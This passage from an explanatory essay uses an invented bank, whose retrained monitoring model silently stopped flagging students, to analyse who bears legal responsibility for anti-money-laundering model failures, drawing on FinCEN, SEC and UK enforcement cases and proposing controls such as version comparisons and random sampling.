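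The vendor then releases a version that learns from account closures instead of suspicious activity reports (SARs). When the bank's data scientists retrain the model, the new label marks students whom the bank reported but kept as customers as innocent, and the model stops flagging students. Validators pass the model because it catches 88% of past closures, up from 85%. The Bank Secrecy Act officer approves the release, and the board reads one line about it in a quarterly report. Two years later the police subpoena the records of several student accounts, and an investigator realizes that the model hasn't flagged a student since the update. By then the bank has failed to file about 240 SARs.

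| | Made the choice? | Could explain it? | Could change it? | Could face a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, the default label | The method, but not its effect at this bank | In a later version | Very unlikely |
| Data scientists | Yes, they accepted the label | Yes, if they had compared the two versions | Yes, with approval | In theory |
| Validators | They chose the test | The test result | They could block the release | In theory |
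| BSA officer | Yes, formally | Only what the approval memo covered | Yes, with control of the system | Yes, if reckless |
| Board | No | No | Yes, through managers and budgets | Yes, but rarely |
| Supervisor | No | No | It could order repairs | No |

The data scientists came closest to making the decision, though they probably thought of it as a software upgrade. They knew that the label had changed, and they could have found the missing students by listing the customers whom only the old version flagged. The vendor couldn't have made that list, because it didn't know which customers this bank reports and keeps.

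The validators had the power to stop the release, but they used a test that the model was bound to pass because both relied on the same label. According to an opinion piece in American Banker, validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for tools that keep changing afterwards, and vendors update the most advanced models continuously. That is a fair defense for validators of a language model that a bank uses through an online service, but the invented bank's model changed once, on a known date, and its validators had both versions to compare.

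The BSA officer signed the approval, but the memo behind it mentioned only the better score. The board could have paid for better testing, though no director would have known to ask about students. Supervisors don't normally approve monitoring models in advance, and the examiner may have seen only a validation report with a good result.

### Why the bank stays responsible

The law puts the duty to report on the institution, so it doesn't have to decide which of the people involved is answerable. The institution keeps that duty even when it buys or borrows a model. Merrill Lynch relied on scoring software that Bank of America ran for the whole group, and the SEC found that Merrill had "retained all responsibility" for complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. The 2026 settlement was the SEC's third with Merrill over unfiled suspicious activity reports in under nine years. Coinbase Europe also paid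 a penalty for faults in software that its American sister company ran.

There are good reasons to hold the bank answerable rather than the vendor. The bank picks the vendor, earns money from the customers, and is the only party that holds both the model's scores and the customers' files. If a contract could move the duty to the vendor, banks would have a reason to buy from whichever vendor had the least to lose.

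In October 2026 FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States, and credited $750 million of it to a penalty from the OCC, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. The U.S. Treasury calls this the third-largest penalty in its history. In an earlier order against the bank, the OCC (2024) found a "systemic failure to ensure that its transaction monitoring system had appropriate thresholds". Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* reports that compliance officers elsewhere have taken the penalty as a warning about poor oversight of monitoring technology.

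Private lawsuits add to the institution's costs. After the penalty, plaintiffs in two class actions alleged that Bank of America failed to monitor more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions, according to Law360's *BofA Sued After $1.2B Fine For AML Compliance Gaps*.

Holding the whole bank responsible establishes who pays, but it doesn't make checking for problems anyone's job. UBS was fully responsible for its foreign-currency wires, yet no group there was assigned to trace the data. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine, often years after the people whose decisions led to it have left.

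### Can a bank willfully miss what it never saw?

FinCEN's large civil penalties require a willful violation, which in law covers more than deliberate lawbreaking. In the Bank of America order, FinCEN writes that the government need only show "reckless disregard or willful blindness". It doesn't have to show that the bank knew its conduct was illegal or had a bad motive. Bank of America admitted to willfulness only in this sense, as UBS had two months earlier.

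The US Supreme Court has defined recklessness and willful blindness in other areas of law. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about credit reports, it described recklessness as running an unjustifiably high risk that is known, or so obvious that it should be known. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, it described willful blindness as believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

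Nobody at the invented bank suspected that the student alerts had disappeared, so willful blindness doesn't apply. Recklessness depends on how obvious the risk was, and the bank has a respectable defense because it used the vendor's recommended label, had separate staff validate the model, and saw the score improve.

The BSA's penalties are much larger for willful violations than for negligent ones. According to FinCEN, the maximum for a willful program failure is $71,545 a day, or about $52 million over two years. The 240 missing SARs could add $17 million, or more if the transactions were large. The penalties for negligence are roughly $1,400 for a violation and a little over $100,000 for a pattern of them.

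The willfulness requirement restricts FinCEN more than it restricts other agencies. To sanction a broker-dealer for acting willfully, the SEC need only find that "the person charged with the duty knows what he is doing", a test it applied to Merrill in 2026. The OCC can use banking law to make a bank repair its program without finding willfulness.

FinCEN could also reply that failing to test was reckless. Changing a model's label changes what it detects, so the risk of losing a typology is foreseeable, and comparing the two versions would have taken the bank only a few days. On this view, a validation that couldn't have detected the problem is a weak defense.

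#### How far do past orders support that reply?

The UBS order offers some support. Nobody at UBS seems to have realized that its new system was missing wires until FinCEN began asking questions. FinCEN still faulted the firm for not tracing its data and having no exception queue, and determined that its violations were willful.

But UBS had promised in 2018 to repair its monitoring of these same wires. The law firm Miller & Chevalier attributes the new order largely to changes UBS failed to make after its earlier settlement (*FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*, 2026). FinCEN also judged the program as a whole, so we can't tell from its order whether an untested data feed would have been enough for a penalty without the earlier warning. U.S. Bank and TD Bank had also been warned. All three firms settled, so no court has ruled on the argument.

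These orders therefore give FinCEN a strong basis for penalizing a bank that ignores a known gap, and some basis for penalizing one that was warned and then failed to test the repair. They don't yet cover a bank that tested in good faith but chose the wrong test.

Suppose an investigator at the invented bank had emailed the BSA officer after 14 months to ask what had happened to the student cases, and nobody had replied. The remaining ten months would look much more like reckless disregard, with a maximum penalty of about $22 million for the program failure alone.

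The rule on willful blindness exists partly to stop managers from deciding that it is safer if nobody asks. It could cover U.S. Bank's decision to stop its below-the-line tests after they kept finding reportable activity. But the rule reaches only deliberate avoidance, so it wouldn't cover a bank where nobody thinks to ask.

### The $450,000 penalty on a U.S. Bank executive

In March 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 over the alert caps. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020) describes the case as the first of its kind, and the consultancy StoneTurn's *Individual Accountability in AML Actions* (2020) describes the fine as FinCEN's largest on an individual compliance officer at the time. FinCEN had earlier sought $1 million from Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of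 the money transmitter MoneyGram, but settled for $250,000 in 2017.

LaFontaine headed U.S. Bank's compliance department before becoming chief operational risk officer. FinCEN penalized him for failing to prevent the bank's violations during his tenure. The warnings it listed included those from the OCC and staff memos about an overstretched team. Two subordinates had also told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for the same practice.

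Some people in the industry thought the penalty might be unlawful because only AML officers and the board are technically accountable for gaps in a program, according to ACFCS, a professional association for financial crime specialists. The BSA places the duty to have a program on the institution, but its penalty provision also covers partners, directors, officers and employees who willfully violate the law. In 2016 a federal judge let the government's case against Haider proceed on that basis. LaFontaine agreed to a consent order, so no court decided whether the same reasoning applies to a risk officer.

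LaFontaine's case is much easier to judge than one about a learned model. Anyone could see that a cap of 500 alerts a month left work undone. His subordinates told him what the caps did, and he was senior enough to press for more staff or higher limits. The BSA officer at the invented bank had only a memo reporting a better score. To penalize that officer, FinCEN would have to show that a competent person would have seen the danger anyway. If a data scientist had added "the new version flags no students" to the memo and the officer had still signed, the two cases would be much more alike.

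Personal penalties may also make executives less willing to receive warning memos from their staff, since FinCEN's case against LaFontaine depended on such warnings. His fine was large for one person, but it was less than 0.1% of the $613 million that StoneTurn gives as the bank's total.

More cases against individuals are possible. FinCEN kept its right to bring claims against UBS's current and former directors, officers and employees when it settled with the firm. UBS must also help with any investigation of those people, or of its agents and consultants.

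### Would a British manager be easier to penalize?

Britain's senior managers regime, which began in 2016, requires banks to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and one of them must be responsible for the bank's policies against financial crime. The money laundering reporting officer needs the regulator's approval to take the job.

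Regulators can penalize a senior manager if the bank broke a rule in an area that manager ran and the manager didn't take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably be expected to take. Regulators don't have to show that the manager was reckless. The government originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea, so regulators have to prove that the manager didn't.

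At the invented bank, a British regulator would therefore ask whether it was reasonable to approve a new label without checking which customers the model would stop flagging. That standard is much easier for a regulator to meet than FinCEN's. The manager could still point to the validation report, and the regulator would have to show that a reasonable manager would have checked further.

The most relevant British case involved a bank's computer systems, not money laundering. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British bank regulator, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its outsourcing properly, such as getting enough assurance that its supplier was ready. A manager who accepted a vendor's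 new label on trust could face similar questions.

The United States has no regime as broad as Britain's, although New York's annual certification at least ties a named person to the monitoring program. Even in Britain, the named person may be several levels above anyone who understands the label, so the regime makes it clearer whom to penalize but doesn't ensure that this person can explain the model.

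### Has a regulator penalized a vendor?

No US or British regulator appears to have publicly penalized a software vendor because its monitoring model missed laundering. None of the orders against U.S. Bank, TD Bank, UBS, Coinbase Europe or Merrill penalized a vendor. U.S. Bank and TD Bank had both relied on their vendors' advice or settings, but regulators held the banks responsible for the results.

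The Bank Secrecy Act's penalty provision covers financial institutions and the people who run or work for them, so it normally excludes software companies. US banking law does let supervisors act against contractors who knowingly or recklessly take part in a violation that seriously harms a bank. But that power would be hard to use against a vendor that released a better-scoring version of its software without knowing how one client bank treated students.

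Regulators have held consultants to account for their work in this field. In 2014, PwC's regulatory advisory business agreed to pay $25 million to New York's Department of Financial Services, which found that the business had given in to pressure from a Japanese bank and softened a report to regulators about the bank's payments. The case concerned misleading a regulator, so it gives little guidance on an honest design choice that turns out badly.

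A bank can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the contract may limit what the vendor owes. If it does, the vendor has little financial reason to look for laundering typologies that the model no longer detects after an update, even though it may have made the same change at dozens of banks. A contract could require the vendor to announce every change to a label or training method, and to tell all its customers when one of them finds a gap. This would cost the vendor little, but it might fail because the vendor would decide which changes were worth announcing.

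### How could a bank assign responsibility in advance?

A bank can start by naming one owner for each label and each cut-off score. The owner should be able to write down what counts as a positive case and who is left out. At the invented bank, someone who had to write "customers whose accounts we closed" might well have remembered the students whom the bank reports but keeps as customers. This takes a few hours a year for each label or score. It will fail if the owner leaves and nobody takes over, or if the owner has the title without the power, as TD's BSA officer did. The owner therefore needs the right to stop a release, and the bank should record the name of anyone who overrules them.

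The bank can also treat retraining as a change to its definition of suspicion and require approval from the BSA officer as well as the model team. This would delay updates, and a bank that retrains every month would need 12 approvals a year. After the first few, the officer would probably sign without reading. The bank could instead require full approval only when the label changes, or when the share of past cases that the model catches in any typology falls by more than, say, ten percentage points. The student cases would have met either condition. The bank should measure the fall from the last version that the officer fully approved, because otherwise the model could decline by nine points at each retraining without needing full approval.

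The officer can't give that approval meaningfully without a record of which customers each new version starts or stops flagging. Staff run the old and new versions on the same month's customers and review everyone flagged by only one of them. Suppose each version flags 200 people and 140 are flagged by both. That leaves 60 customers dropped and 60 added, or about 90 hours of reviewing at 45 minutes each. Forty of the 60 dropped customers would be students, a pattern reviewers would easily notice. The comparison can't reveal a laundering method that neither version catches.

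Lawyers may object to such a record because it proves what the bank knew. Their concern is reasonable, since the SEC used Merrill's own samples against it. But FinCEN also considers whether a firm acted promptly when it discovered a problem and whether it disclosed it voluntarily. Whether the record helped or hurt a bank would therefore depend on whether the bank fixed the gap.

Routine samples of unflagged customers can cover what the comparison leaves out. If the bank reviews 300 random customers a month, which takes 225 hours, it has about a 6% chance each month of including at least one of the ten reportable students. Over two years the chance rises to about 76%. If it draws all 300 from its 2,000 student accounts instead, the chance is about 80% in the first month, but someone has to think of checking students first. FinCEN required a similar mix of targeted and broader review at UBS.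 The consultant reviewing the firm's program may concentrate on customers UBS rated high risk but must include some it rated medium or low.

These samples usually find nothing, so they are easy to cut when the alert queue grows. The manager who has to clear the queue should therefore not be responsible for them, and any decision to stop them should go to the board with a written reason.
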